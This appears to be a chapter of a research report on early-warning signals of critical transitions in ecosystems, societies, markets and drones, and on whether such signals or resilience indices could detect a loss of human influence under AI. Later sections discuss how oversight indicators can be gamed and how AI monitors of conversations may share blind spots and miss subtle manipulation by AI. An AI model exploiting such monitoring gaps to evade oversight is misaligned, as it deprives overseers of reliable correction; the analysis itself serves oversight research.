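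In the cubic model at r = 0, the boundary of the basin lies 1 unit below the upper state. If σ is 0.1, the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.05, so a chance crossing would take a deviation of 20 standard deviations. If σ grows to 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.3, and a little more than three standard deviations is enough. The recovery rate near the upper state is 2 in both cases, so autocorrelation gives no warning. Variance does rise, because the shocks are stronger, but a single huge shock could cause the same collapse with no warning.

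Noise can also make a critical transition happen earlier. At r = −0.38, the upper state and the boundary are 0.11 apart. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16, so the system would probably have collapsed before it reached the last row of the table.

Ashwin and colleagues illustrate rate-induced tipping with a model that can be written as

dx/dt = (x + d)² − m,

where m is a positive constant and the driver d rises at a constant speed v. For any fixed d, there is a stable state at x = −d − √m, and the boundary lies 2√m above it. Raising d moves both by the same amount, so no level of the driver removes the stable state or brings the boundary closer. But the system has to follow a moving target. Its position relative to the driver, y = x + d, changes at the rate

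dy/dt = y² − m + v,

and this equation has a stable resting state only if v is less than m. With m = 1, a system that starts in its stable state can follow a driver that rises at a speed of 0.9, but it loses track of one that rises at 1.1.

A researcher who held this driver still and timed recoveries would find the same rate, 2√m, at every level of d, and no sign of danger. The rate would drop to 2√(m − v) while the driver was moving, so a slow acceleration could give some warning, but a sudden one would give none.

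Panahi, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks*, simulated this kind of collapse in ten real networks of plants and pollinators. For each network they took 100,000 starting states from which all species would survive under constant conditions, then raised the pollinators' rate of decline at different speeds. The share of starting states that ended in collapse closely followed B·e^(−CT), where T is the time the change takes and B and C are constants for each network. Panahi and colleagues conclude that slowing the change may not help unless it practically stops, but their formula suggests that a smaller slowdown can also help. For a network from the Canary Islands, the share is 36 per cent if the change is instantaneous, about 5 per cent if it takes 10 time units and about 0.1 per cent if it takes 30.

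### The record in lakes

The main success outside the laboratory is an experiment that the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and his colleagues published in 2011. Over three years they gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, to a lake full of smaller fish, and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. Dakos and colleagues, who include Carpenter, cite the experiment as evidence that variability can rise before a real ecosystem shifts.

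Carpenter's team knew what was pushing the lake towards a transition, and when. O'Brien and colleagues tested the signals under more ordinary conditions, using monitoring data from the nine lakes in which they had found few critical transitions. They analysed 44 plankton series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. To help each method perform as well as possible, they used the data preparation that worked best for it on the lakes with transitions.

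Most indicators still did no better than chance. The classic moving-window method, applied to one kind of plankton at a time, was right in only 29 per cent of cases on yearly data. A machine-learning model detected about 90 per cent of the critical transitions, but it also predicted them in most of the other series, correctly ruling them out in only 20 per cent of those series on monthly data and 6 per cent on yearly data. When O'Brien and colleagues rescaled the model's training data, the pattern reversed, and the model missed nearly all the transitions.

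The best all-round indicator combined the records of many kinds of plankton into one measure of how slowly the community was changing. On yearly data, it detected 70 per cent of the approaching transitions and correctly gave no alarm in 52 per cent of the other cases. Suppose a government monitors 1,000 lakes with this indicator, and 100 of them (10 per cent) are approaching a critical transition:

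- Among the 100 lakes in danger, the indicator raises 70 alarms.
- Among the 900 others, it raises an alarm in 48 per cent, or 432.
- Of the 502 alarms in total, 70 are right, which is about 14 per cent.

An alarm thus raises the estimated risk from 10 to 14 per cent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 6 per cent. This increase might justify a closer look at a lake, but hardly an expensive rescue. For half the alarms to be right, the indicator would have to give no alarm for about 92 per cent of the safe lakes instead of 52 per cent. A smaller share of alarms is right when transitions are rarer. If only 2 per cent of the lakes were in danger, about 3 per cent of alarms would be right.

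Short records are part of the explanation, since the yearly series had a median of only 17 observations, too few to estimate a change in autocorrelation with confidence. But the same indicator did slightly worse on the much longer monthly series from the same lakes, so more frequent sampling did not solve the problem. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that ecologists use measures of stability that remain meaningful where no critical transition is possible.

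### False alarms and hindsight

A steady trend can look like critical slowing down. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) added two kinds of random noise to each of twelve smooth curves of growth and decay, none of which could produce a critical transition. Standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose in 11 of the resulting series. Both statistics rise because, as a window moves along a steepening curve, the values inside it spread further apart while neighbouring values stay close together.

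Removing the trend first eliminated every one of these false signals. Jäger and Füllsack found the same in global surface temperatures, where both statistics rose in the raw data but not after detrending. They leave open whether detrending can also remove true signals. O'Brien and colleagues found that data preparation alone could improve a method's chance of being right by up to 24 percentage points. An analyst who tries several ways of preparing the data and reports only the one that worked will therefore overstate how well the signals predict.

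Hindsight creates another bias, which Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare to a mistake in a California criminal trial. The prosecution argued that fewer than one person in 12 million would match the culprit's description, so the defendant, who matched it, was almost certainly guilty. But among millions of people, several innocent ones might match. Similarly, a record that ends in collapse may match the expected warning pattern even though nothing was undermining the system.

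Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that faced random births and deaths under constant conditions. Of 1,000 populations, 266 collapsed by chance. Among these, rising variance and autocorrelation appeared far more often than in the simulations as a whole. A population that crosses the collapse threshold by chance usually does so through a quick run of bad luck, which moves it steadily in one direction. Near the end of a record, that movement looks like slow recovery from disturbances.

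Boettiger and Hastings argue that a forecaster could not have used these signals, even though the populations did collapse. At the time of the forecast, each population still tended strongly to return to its normal size, and most others in the same position would have recovered. A test therefore needs cases that survived as well as cases that collapsed, or repeated experiments in which researchers keep every result.

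In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (November 2026) analysed temperatures from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five colonies were infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed. The other five were treated for mites and survived. Temperature variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones.

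Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32, autocorrelation 0.48, and a fall in mean temperature 0.57. The fall in mean temperature scored 0.66 on readings taken every 20 minutes. The data come from ten hives, so these differences are uncertain, but they give no reason to prefer variance or autocorrelation to mean temperature.

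The theory may apply to bees, since recovery slowed as more foragers died in three mathematical models of a colony. But the simulations needed about 1,600 days of data before the signal became statistically significant, and an infested colony can collapse within one or two years. In the same models, the healthy colony shrinks steadily to nothing as deaths increase, which helps explain why a simple average was the better guide. Temperature is also an imperfect measure of a colony's strength, because in some hives it held steady while the number of bees fell.

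### Pueblo societies

Archaeologists divide the history of Pueblo societies between about AD 500 and 1300 into periods, each with its own architecture, pottery and pattern of settlement. Construction grew during each period, then dropped sharply, and people adopted new ways of building and living. Scheffer and colleagues examined five such transformations and found that autocorrelation and variance in tree felling both rose before four of them. They estimate the probability that chance alone would produce such trends at 0.0038.

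They explain the pattern with a model of public attitudes. The average attitude towards change, A, runs from −1 (everyone is content) to +1 (everyone wants change), and each year's value depends on the last:

A(next year) = tanh(P + cA + random shocks).

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. P is how serious people think their problems are, and c is how strongly they conform to one another. If c is greater than 1, conformity can keep opinion in a discontented society from flipping until P passes a threshold. For small shocks, the autocorrelation of A is c(1 − A²), which rises to 1 at the threshold. If c is 1 or less, the model has only one stable attitude for each P, and opinion changes without a threshold.

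Bad harvests alone don't explain the transformations, because conditions for growing maize were at times worse in the middle of a period than at its end. Archaeologists have found other signs of strain, including growing inequality and violence towards the end of several periods. In the last transformation, in the late 1200s, the remaining farmers left the region during a severe climatic downturn. This transformation was the exception, because tree felling showed no clear loss of resilience beforehand. Scheffer and colleagues suspect outside pressures mattered more this time, though they note the record for this period was short.

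Tree felling is an indirect measure of what people thought of their society. Scheffer and colleagues also chose periods they knew had ended in transformation, so the study cannot show how often the same signals appear in societies that then carry on unchanged. The small probability of a chance result means only that random fluctuations with the same rhythm would rarely produce such trends.

*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) examined how much settlements varied in size in two regions of the same area. In the Zuni region, people moved from scattered houses into large planned towns between about 1260 and 1300, but they stayed in the region. In the Mesa Verde region, tens of thousands of people left and never returned to live there. Variation in settlement size increased before both events, so on its own it did not distinguish reorganisation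 from abandonment.

Public buildings were a better clue. Plaza sizes became more varied in Mesa Verde but not in Zuni. In Zuni, the share of ceremonial buildings with restricted access fell from 47 per cent to zero, while in Mesa Verde it was still 44 per cent just before the region emptied. Spielmann and colleagues infer that inclusive institutions helped Zuni manage the change and that rival factions made matters worse in Mesa Verde, but this is a hypothesis because it rests on only two cases.

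The warning in Zuni may also have been the start of the change itself, because variation peaked there when a few settlements had already grown into the first large towns. The data, which come in 50-year intervals, are too coarse to measure autocorrelation and so test for slowing. The two Pueblo studies also disagree about whether there was a warning before the final emigration. Settlement sizes in Mesa Verde varied more beforehand, but tree felling across the wider region gave no clear warning, so an observer's conclusion could have depended on which measure they tracked.

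### Financial crashes

Financial markets have better records than most ecosystems. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, analysed daily prices from three American and two European stock markets. Their data for the Dow Jones index of American shares covered 115 years, including the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Autocorrelation showed little or no upward trend before any major crash in any of the five markets, but variance rose strongly before all four Dow Jones crashes.

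Guttal and colleagues reproduced this combination with a cubic model almost identical to the one above. They kept the driver constant and gradually made the random shocks stronger. Variance rose but autocorrelation did not, and eventually a shock pushed the system into its other state. They conclude that financial crashes are probably noise-induced. If so, the theory of critical slowing down doesn't apply to them, though rising variance could still be a useful warning.

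Rising variance in the Dow Jones record was a correct warning about half the time. Variance rose strongly 16 times. Guttal and colleagues link nine of these episodes to a crash or a lesser crisis and count seven as false alarms. Their count is generous, because it includes a signal in 1926 as a warning of the 1929 crash and one that began in 1995 as a warning of the 2000 crash. If a warning counts only when a crisis follows within a year of its start, seven of the 16 were right. Guttal and colleagues also identified the signals first and then looked for crises to match them, which makes matches easier to find.

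Results from other markets are similar but less consistent. Tu, D'Odorico and Suweis (2020), in *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse in crypto-currency*, found that standard deviation rose around the boom and bust of 2017 and 2018, while autocorrelation stayed high without a clear trend. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that signals differed across seven waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets.

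*Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* reports a dissenting result. It uses networks to trace how price movements in one European stock market influence others. Before market shifts, the networks switched rapidly between tightly and loosely clustered patterns. Such "flickering" can precede a transition in a very noisy system, so markets may give a warning that autocorrelation misses. But this study, too, tested its signals on past shifts, where hindsight can make them look more reliable than they are.

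### What made the successes possible

The clearest recent success comes from engineering. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew a four-propeller drone with varying damage to its propeller blades. The drone's automatic controller compensates for damage, so a drone close to losing control can appear to fly normally. The drone consistently lost control with 30 per cent of a blade missing, and sometimes with 15 per cent missing in demanding conditions.

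In 247 flights with 0, 10 or 15 per cent damage, the autocorrelation of rotor speeds rose with the damage. A reading from a drone with 10 per cent damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone about 59 per cent of the time, even though the damage hardly affected the drone's flight path. With 15 per cent damage, the figure rose to 76 per cent. Readings from damaged and undamaged drones overlap considerably, so one high reading is weak evidence of damage. The flights also tested whether the signal tracks damage, which is easier than predicting when a particular drone will crash.

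The drone study and Carpenter's lake experiment had advantages over the field studies. In both, researchers controlled the cause of the decline, increased it gradually or in steps, had a healthy system for comparison, and frequently measured something closely tied to the system's stability. The drone team could also repeat the experiment hundreds of times.

The method can fail if even one of these advantages is missing. The bee researchers had frequent readings and healthy colonies for comparison, but hive temperature was a poor guide to a colony's strength. The yearly lake records tracked the plankton directly but contained too few observations. Stock markets supplied more than a century of daily prices, but the slowing that the method looks for probably never occurred. The Pueblo study is the most encouraging exception, because the method worked even though nobody controlled the decline.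 The study relied on eight centuries of yearly records and on periods several times longer than its 60-year window, except in the last century.

Even in the drone experiments, a reading meant little without a record of how the same drone had flown when it was working properly. The signal showed that stability had fallen, but not which fault was responsible or how much further stability could fall before the drone lost control. Van Beers and colleagues caution that a system already close to instability when monitoring begins may fail before the readings change noticeably.

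## Could early-warning signals detect a loss of human influence?

No study appears to have applied early-warning signals to measurements of human influence under AI, although several writers have suggested something similar. *The enrichment paradox* recommends watching for slower recovery and rising variance in the skills of people who use AI, but doesn't test this on data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that, once researchers have defined disempowerment more clearly, forecasting methods or long-term studies might detect it in armed forces before its worst effects occur.

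Disempowerment can be hard to measure even when it is precisely defined. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal index for a person who takes advice from an AI. The index is what the person could have achieved without the adviser, minus what they can expect to achieve with it, both judged by the goals they had at the start. Researchers cannot observe the same person with and without advice at the same time, so they would have to estimate one of the two outcomes from a comparison group.

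In the closest attempt, *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) asks whether science as an institution could be losing capacity while the numbers of researchers, papers and journals keep growing. He wants to track how often researchers make breakthroughs, how much of their work checks earlier results, how much the public trusts them, and what people and resources they have. He hopes to find early-warning signals in such data, but says the indicators still need to be built and validated.

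His examples show that a long record may not be enough. By one index, the average paper's tendency to open new research directions fell by about 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010, but researchers still dispute whether the index measures that tendency.

### Which quantity to watch

Huang and Vishnoi's delegation model suggests what to measure. Suppose an expert with skill near 1 delegates almost nothing, until a busy month pushes the delegation level p up a little. With skill at 1 and p small, Huang and Vishnoi's second equation becomes

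dp/dt = −κ(1 − θₐ)² · p.

The rise in delegation therefore decays at the rate κ(1 − θₐ)², where κ is how quickly people adjust their habits and (1 − θₐ)² is the AI's average error. The table shows the result for κ = 3. These figures come from the equations, and nobody has measured them in people.

| AI skill | Return rate | Time for a rise in delegation to halve | Autocorrelation over one time unit |
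|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 5.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 23 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | Never | No stable state to return to |

As AI improves, experts take longer to drop a temporary habit of delegating. Their test scores would not show this slowing. When delegation is near zero, an expert whose skill has slipped to 0.95 needs about 21 time units of practice to recover half the loss, whether the AI is weak or strong.

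The equations in *The enrichment paradox* lead to a similar result. Near the high-skill state, delegation falls back at the rate γ(1 − K), which shrinks as AI capability K grows. Skill recovers at about the learning rate α, which doesn't depend on K. The slower fall in delegation eventually slows the recovery of skill too, because people practise less while they delegate. With the baseline values, however, this effect dominates only when K is above about 0.9, which is past the 0.85 threshold that the signal should warn of. The skill data that the paper recommends watching might therefore give the warning too late.

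The signal exists only for people who outperform the AI. Anyone less skilled delegates more from the start, so there is no recovery to measure. Once AI matches the best human performance, the return rate is zero for everyone and the high-skill state is no longer stable. This warning would come too late for tasks that AI already does better than any person.

A sceptic could also point out that testing the AI is easier than timing people's habits. If the model is right, halving the AI's error halves the return rate, so a benchmark would give much the same warning. But people respond to how good they think the AI is. If they believe that an AI with skill 0.8 has skill 0.9, a rise in delegation fades at 0.03 instead of 0.12. So if reliance falls back more slowly than the AI's measured error predicts, people may be overestimating the AI.

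### What records exist

Several kinds of data could serve as a series.

| Candidate series | Length so far | Frequency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| School tests without AI, such as PISA mathematics | Eight rounds from 2003 to 2025, only one of them since ChatGPT appeared | Every three or four years | Scores reflect much besides AI |
| Professionals' unaided work, such as the Polish colonoscopies | Three months before AI and three months after | Every examination | Too short, and the workload changed |
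| Randomly chosen tasks without AI, as Huang and Vishnoi propose | Only an invented example of four periods | Could be weekly | Costs time and may lower the quality of work |
| Overrides of AI advice | Depends on the age of each system | Every decision | A fall can have opposite meanings |
| Share of work done without human steering | A few years at most | Daily, from software logs | Clicking "approve" may count as steering |
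| Signs of dependence in conversations, as in *Who's in Charge?* | About a year, from late 2024 to late 2025 | Continuous | Doesn't follow individuals over time |

The conversation data come closest to measuring reliance directly. Besides potential distortions of belief and action, *Who's in Charge?* rates how dependent users seem, from treating the AI as one resource among many to being unable to get through the day without it. Rates of potential and actual disempowerment were higher when users seemed more dependent. To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a person who relied heavily on AI during a crisis later stopped.

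Mass use of AI chatbots began after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a yearly record of their use would have at most about four observations. The yearly plankton series that O'Brien and colleagues studied had a median of 17, and most early-warning signals still did no better than chance. Monthly data on chatbot use would give about 48 observations and weekly data about 200, but measuring more often helps only if people's habits also change quickly.

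How quickly they change depends on κ, which nobody has estimated from real data. If one unit of time in the model is a month, each half of a four-year record has 24 observations. A rise in autocorrelation from 0.47 to 0.89 between the halves would be about twice its standard error, which is barely enough to notice, and a rise from 0.89 to 0.97 would be smaller than its standard error. If the unit is a year, a one-time rise in delegation to an AI with skill 0.8 would take almost six years to shrink by half, which is longer than people have had chatbots.

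The choice of time series matters as much as its length. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analyse a measurement that combines a part of the system that is losing stability with a part that fluctuates as it always has. Suppose an observer raises the alarm when total variance has risen by 50 per cent. By their equations, the alarm comes when the driver has covered 56 per cent of the distance to the threshold if the series contains only the weakening part, but 97 per cent if nine-tenths of the starting variance comes from the stable part.

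An average exam score is this kind of mixture, since it also varies with the syllabus, the pupils and the difficulty of the exam. A count of how often people use AI for a particular task would vary less for unrelated reasons. Inertia can also hide the signal. In a second model, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen find that with strong friction, autocorrelation is close to 1 long before the threshold, so it has little room to rise. Multi-year software contracts might have a similar effect on an agency's delegation level.

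For slow and steady losses, a simple trend may be a better guide than any of these signals. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* assumes that institutions lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year, based on research on outsourcing and reliance on AI. At that rate, an agency would lose 28 per cent of its capacity in four years. A yearly test of unaided work could reveal a loss that large even if autocorrelation never changed.

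Some losses don't recover at all, so there is no recovery to slow down. For these, Sobkowicz borrows an equation that engineers use for metal under a constant load:

dω/dt = C · (L / (1 − ω))^ν.

Here ω (omega) is the damage, from 0 (intact) to 1 (broken), L is the load, and C and ν (nu) depend on the material. As damage grows, the remaining metal carries more of the load, so the damage speeds up. With ν = 3, damage reaches 20 per cent after 59 per cent of the metal's life and 50 per cent after 94 per cent. An office that doesn't replace retiring experts may follow a similar course, because those who remain have more AI output to check and less time to train anyone. The warning sign would be accelerating losses. Sobkowicz has not fitted the equation to data from any institution.

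### Removing the AI and timing the recovery

Researchers can create a disturbance instead of waiting for one, which is called active probing. The nearest example in ecology is Carpenter's lake experiment, which Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes include among controlled experiments on whole ecosystems. To probe a team, a manager would take AI away for a fixed period and then give it back, which would stop well short of causing a regime shift.

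The immediate drop in performance would show how well the team copes without AI. How performance changes afterwards would help show which theory of skill loss is right. As Park, Kim and Han point out, simple models of decay predict a steady rebound once the AI is removed. Their own equation predicts a slow start. With no delegation, someone at capability 0.05 improves less than a quarter as fast as someone at 0.5. A short probe would cover only the slow start, so observers might wrongly conclude that the skill was permanently lost.

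Another measurement is how quickly people resume delegating when the AI returns. Near full dependence, Huang and Vishnoi's equations imply that delegation recovers at the rate κ(1 − (1 − θₐ)²), where θₐ is the AI's skill. With κ = 3 and θₐ = 0.8, half of the gap closes in about 0.24 time units. With the same AI, an expert's temporary rise in delegation takes 5.8 units to halve. A team that resumes its old level of delegation almost at once is therefore more likely to be on the low-skill side of the boundary. This is only a clue, because a team might also resume quickly for convenience or because a manager told it to.

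Probes need enough tasks to distinguish a real decline from chance. Suppose a worker's success rate without AI falls from 80 to 70 per cent between two probes of 50 tasks each. The fall is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With ten workers and 500 tasks in each probe, the same fall would be almost four times its standard error. Managers would also have to choose the teams and dates at random.

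A hospital could not ethically withdraw a tool that prevents deaths just to see how doctors manage without it, but it could test them on simulated cases or old scans. Repeated probes also change the skill they measure, because they give people practice.

### Bans, outages and withdrawals

People sometimes lose access to AI without any researcher planning it. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries.

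A first analysis, of more than 8,000 programmers, found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Programmers may have quickly gone back to working without AI, but some may have regained access to ChatGPT, since the use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose. A later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers found instead that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

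These results don't show that anyone had lost a skill. ChatGPT was only four months old, so people had had little time to forget one. The ban is more useful as a guide to designing future studies. It had a sudden start, a comparison group and daily data from before and after, but the researchers could not be sure who had stopped using AI. A similar ban today would tell us more about dependence, because many people have now used AI for years.

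The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from 12 June to 1 July 2026, but this was a weaker test of human skill because users could switch to other companies' AI. An office that carried on normally might simply have had a second supplier. Researchers would need to separate teams that switched from teams that worked unaided, and the teams that chose to work unaided would probably be the more skilled ones.

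Ordinary outages happen more often but usually last only hours. They can show whether staff remember the manual procedure, but they are too short for people to relearn a lost skill, and many will just postpone the work until the system returns. An outage therefore tests coping capacity better than recovery. To learn anything from one, an organisation would need to record beforehand which tasks it delegates and how well people do them unaided.

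### When AI improves faster than people adjust

Early-warning signals work only if the driver changes much more slowly than the system recovers. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen state this requirement and add that random shocks must be faster than the recovery. If the driver changes too quickly, the statistics describe a system that has already changed by the time anyone calculates them.

AI capability may break this rule. Suppose an AI's skill rises evenly from 0.8 to 0.9 over ten time units, with κ = 3. Half of any temporary rise in delegation at the start would still be there at the end. An analyst who fitted a single return rate to this period would get 0.07, although the true rate fell from 0.12 to 0.03. The mismatch gets worse as AI improves, because recovery keeps slowing but AI progress may not slow with it.

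Companies also release AI models in steps. If a new model makes delegation jump from 20 to 30 per cent in a month, variance and autocorrelation both rise in any window that includes the jump, even if people's habits are otherwise just as stable. Removing the jump from the data, like removing a trend, might also remove a real signal.

Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, tested how early-warning signals behave when a driver changes too fast for a system to follow. They simulated several systems, including a simple model of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, and compared runs that tipped with runs that did not. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise in both groups, so they poorly predicted which runs would tip.

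Their alternative uses a record of the driver as well as the system. A computer learns a simplified description of how the two change together and predicts the next state. The prediction error grew much more in the runs that tipped, because the system was falling behind its moving target. Nathaniel and colleagues also tested the method on real records, such as measurements from before a 1996 blackout in western North America. These records were known to contain a transition, so they cannot show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

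For AI, this suggests recording how capable the tools are, as well as how much people delegate to them and how well people perform without them. Even then, the method needs examples of systems that tipped and systems that didn't. Hundreds of hospitals or tax offices might eventually provide these examples, but no comparable group of societies exists.

### Indicators that organisations learn to game

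Unlike lakes, organisations can manipulate the figures used to monitor them. Sobkowicz describes how measures of scientific success became less informative once careers depended on them, as researchers split results into more papers and traded citations. He also argues that nearly all research grants end in reported success because researchers, universities and funders all benefit from claiming it. An agency, its AI supplier and the minister responsible could likewise all benefit from reporting that people remain in control.

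The rate at which staff override AI advice is an obvious target for manipulation. If a regulator expected staff to reject at least 5 per cent of an AI's recommendations, managers could meet the quota with trivial corrections. The override rate is ambiguous even when nobody manipulates it. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10 per cent of cases and staff catch 80 per cent of them, so they override it in 8 per cent of cases. Overrides would fall to 4 per cent if the service improved because the AI made half as many errors, but also if the AI stayed the same and oversight weakened so that staff caught half as many errors.

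Inspectors could distinguish the two by planting known errors and counting how many the staff catch. This measures only error detection, which is one part of oversight. A clerk who spots every planted error but cannot stop a payment would get a perfect score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which requires overseers to understand when to act and have enough control to do so. The paper warns that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

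Surprise also matters, because staff who know the date of a test without AI can practise for it, and a manager can put the best people on duty that day. Random tasks spread through the year are harder to prepare for. But if an office loses funding because of a poor result, people will still look for ways around the test. Sobkowicz adds that an opponent may deliberately attack the weakest part of an institution. A company that wanted less oversight of its AI could concentrate on whatever the indicators left out.

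### When AI does the monitoring

*Who's in Charge?* used AI at almost every stage of its analysis of 1.5 million conversations, because there were too many to read by hand. One Claude model screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a more capable one rated and summarised the rest. The researchers found that the screening kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of a problem.

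An error rate like that is tolerable in a single survey, but in a long series it matters whether the rate stays constant. Suppose harmful conversations became 20 per cent more common while the share that the screening caught fell from 90 to 75 per cent. The recorded number would not change. Conversely, switching to a better screening model could make harm appear to rise suddenly when only detection had improved. Analysts could avoid this by re-rating old conversations with each new model, if privacy rules let them keep the conversations.

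When a company's AI judges conversations with the same company's AI, both models may fail to recognise the same subtle kind of manipulation, in which case the record will contain no sign of it. Ratings from another company's model would help only where that model recognised manipulation that the first one missed.

Human reviewers are the natural safeguard, but they may also depend on AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that even experts rely on it too much, especially on tasks slightly outside their speciality, as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language. Reviewers who check an AI's ratings of conversations may be in that position when a conversation concerns medicine or law. They may also agree with the AI's rating more often if they see it before making their own. High agreement between people and AI could then mean that the AI is accurate or that the reviewers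 have stopped judging for themselves. To tell which, a monitoring office would need some reviewers to rate a random sample without seeing the AI's ratings, and it would have to keep training new reviewers.

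## Can a society's capacity to adapt to AI be measured in advance?

Early-warning signals need a long record of how a system fluctuates, and few institutions have one for their use of AI. Disaster researchers often use a snapshot instead, combining statistics on housing, income, hospitals and other conditions into a capacity index, a score for how well a place would withstand a disaster and recover from it. Several researchers have proposed similar indices for AI. Such scores call for caution, because places with better disaster scores have sometimes suffered worse losses. The AI indices discussed here have not yet been tested against real outcomes.

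### How researchers build an index

Cutter, Burton and Emrich (2010), in *Disaster Resilience Indicators for Benchmarking Baseline Conditions*, introduced one of the most widely cited indices, now called the Baseline Resilience Indicators for Communities (BRIC). It scores American counties. The University of South Carolina's *Baseline Resilience Indicators for Communities* page explains how researchers calculate the current version:

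1. Define the concept. BRIC divides resilience to natural hazards into six "capitals": social, economic, infrastructural, institutional, community and environmental.
2. Choose proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for things nobody can measure directly. BRIC has 49, mostly from federal statistics. Volunteering, for example, is a proxy for community ties.
3. Normalise them, so that dollars, percentages and hospital beds share a scale. Each value x becomes (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest), which runs from 0 to 1.
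4. Weight them. BRIC averages the variables within each capital and counts all six capitals equally.
5. Add the six averages, which gives a total between 0 and 6.

Suppose 70 per cent of a county's households own their homes, and the figure ranges from 40 to 90 per cent across all counties. The county scores (70 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 0.6, on that variable.

Equal weighting is still a choice, and it gives a variable in a capital with five variables twice as much effect on the total as one in a capital with ten. Strengths can also offset weaknesses in the total. Volunteers cannot replace an evacuation route, but a county with the worst infrastructure in the country and the best of everything else would still score 5 out of 6.

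For AI, the third step causes the most trouble. Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2016) point out in *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* that a relative index doesn't register an improvement that happens everywhere. It doesn't register a general decline either. If 80, 60 and 40 per cent of tax officials in three countries can do their work without AI, the countries score 1, 0.5 and 0. If all three percentages halve, the scores stay the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push countries in the same direction, so an index of human influence would need fixed reference points.

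The choice of proxies can also change the result. In *Validating Commonly Used Indicators for Community Resilience Measurement* (2023), Gu, Dillard and colleagues sorted about 3,000 American counties into four groups using 18 common indicators of resilience. They then repeated the sorting with other statistics for the same indicators, and 83 per cent of counties stayed in the same group. When a third set of statistics replaced some of the indicators, only 36 per cent of counties were in the same group all three times.

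Statistics with the same label may measure different things. Gu and colleagues checked this with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely several measures agree. Researchers usually want it to be at least 0.7, but it was 0.33 for the two measures of voting, registration and turnout. Anyone using "voting" as a proxy for political influence would have to decide which one they meant.

### Do the scores predict losses?

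Bakkensen and colleagues tested five American indices on more than 67,000 cases of damage to a county from a natural hazard. The cases came from ten southeastern states between 2000 and 2012 and included Hurricane Katrina. For property damage, they estimated the equation

ln(loss) = β₀ + β₁ · index + β₂ · ln(assets) + β₃ · ln(magnitude) + β₄ · ln(risk) + error.

Here "assets" is the estimated value of what was exposed to the event, "magnitude" is the event's strength, and "risk" is how many such events the county had. If the indices work, β₁ should be negative for a resilience index, because resilient counties should lose less in a comparable event, and positive for a vulnerability index. Bakkensen and colleagues ran similar tests for deaths and for the number of federal disaster declarations in the county.

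| Index | Property damage | Deaths | Disaster declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIC (2010 version) | Opposite of expected | No clear link | Opposite of expected |
| Community Disaster Resilience Index | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| Resilience Capacity Index | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI), by Cutter and others | As expected | No clear link | As expected |
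| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI), now published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | As expected | As expected, but weakly | Opposite of expected, but weakly |

A county whose BRIC score was one standard deviation higher had about 9 per cent more damage in a comparable event. The Community Disaster Resilience Index gave the opposite result, even though the two indices rated counties similarly where they overlapped, with a correlation of 0.81. This may be partly because they covered different areas. The Community Disaster Resilience Index also had the advantage that its creators had already checked it against losses on the Gulf Coast.

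Where an index did work, the full equations, including the strength of the event, explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the variation in losses. A link that weak may help a government compare large groups of counties, but it is of little use for assessing any single county.

The test was also narrow. Damage and deaths mostly reflect a disaster's initial impact, whereas BRIC is meant to cover recovery too, and politics influences disaster declarations. Bakkensen and colleagues object that few of the indices' creators had specified which outcomes a good score should predict, so users apply the indices to almost anything. They stress that they don't mean to condemn any index.

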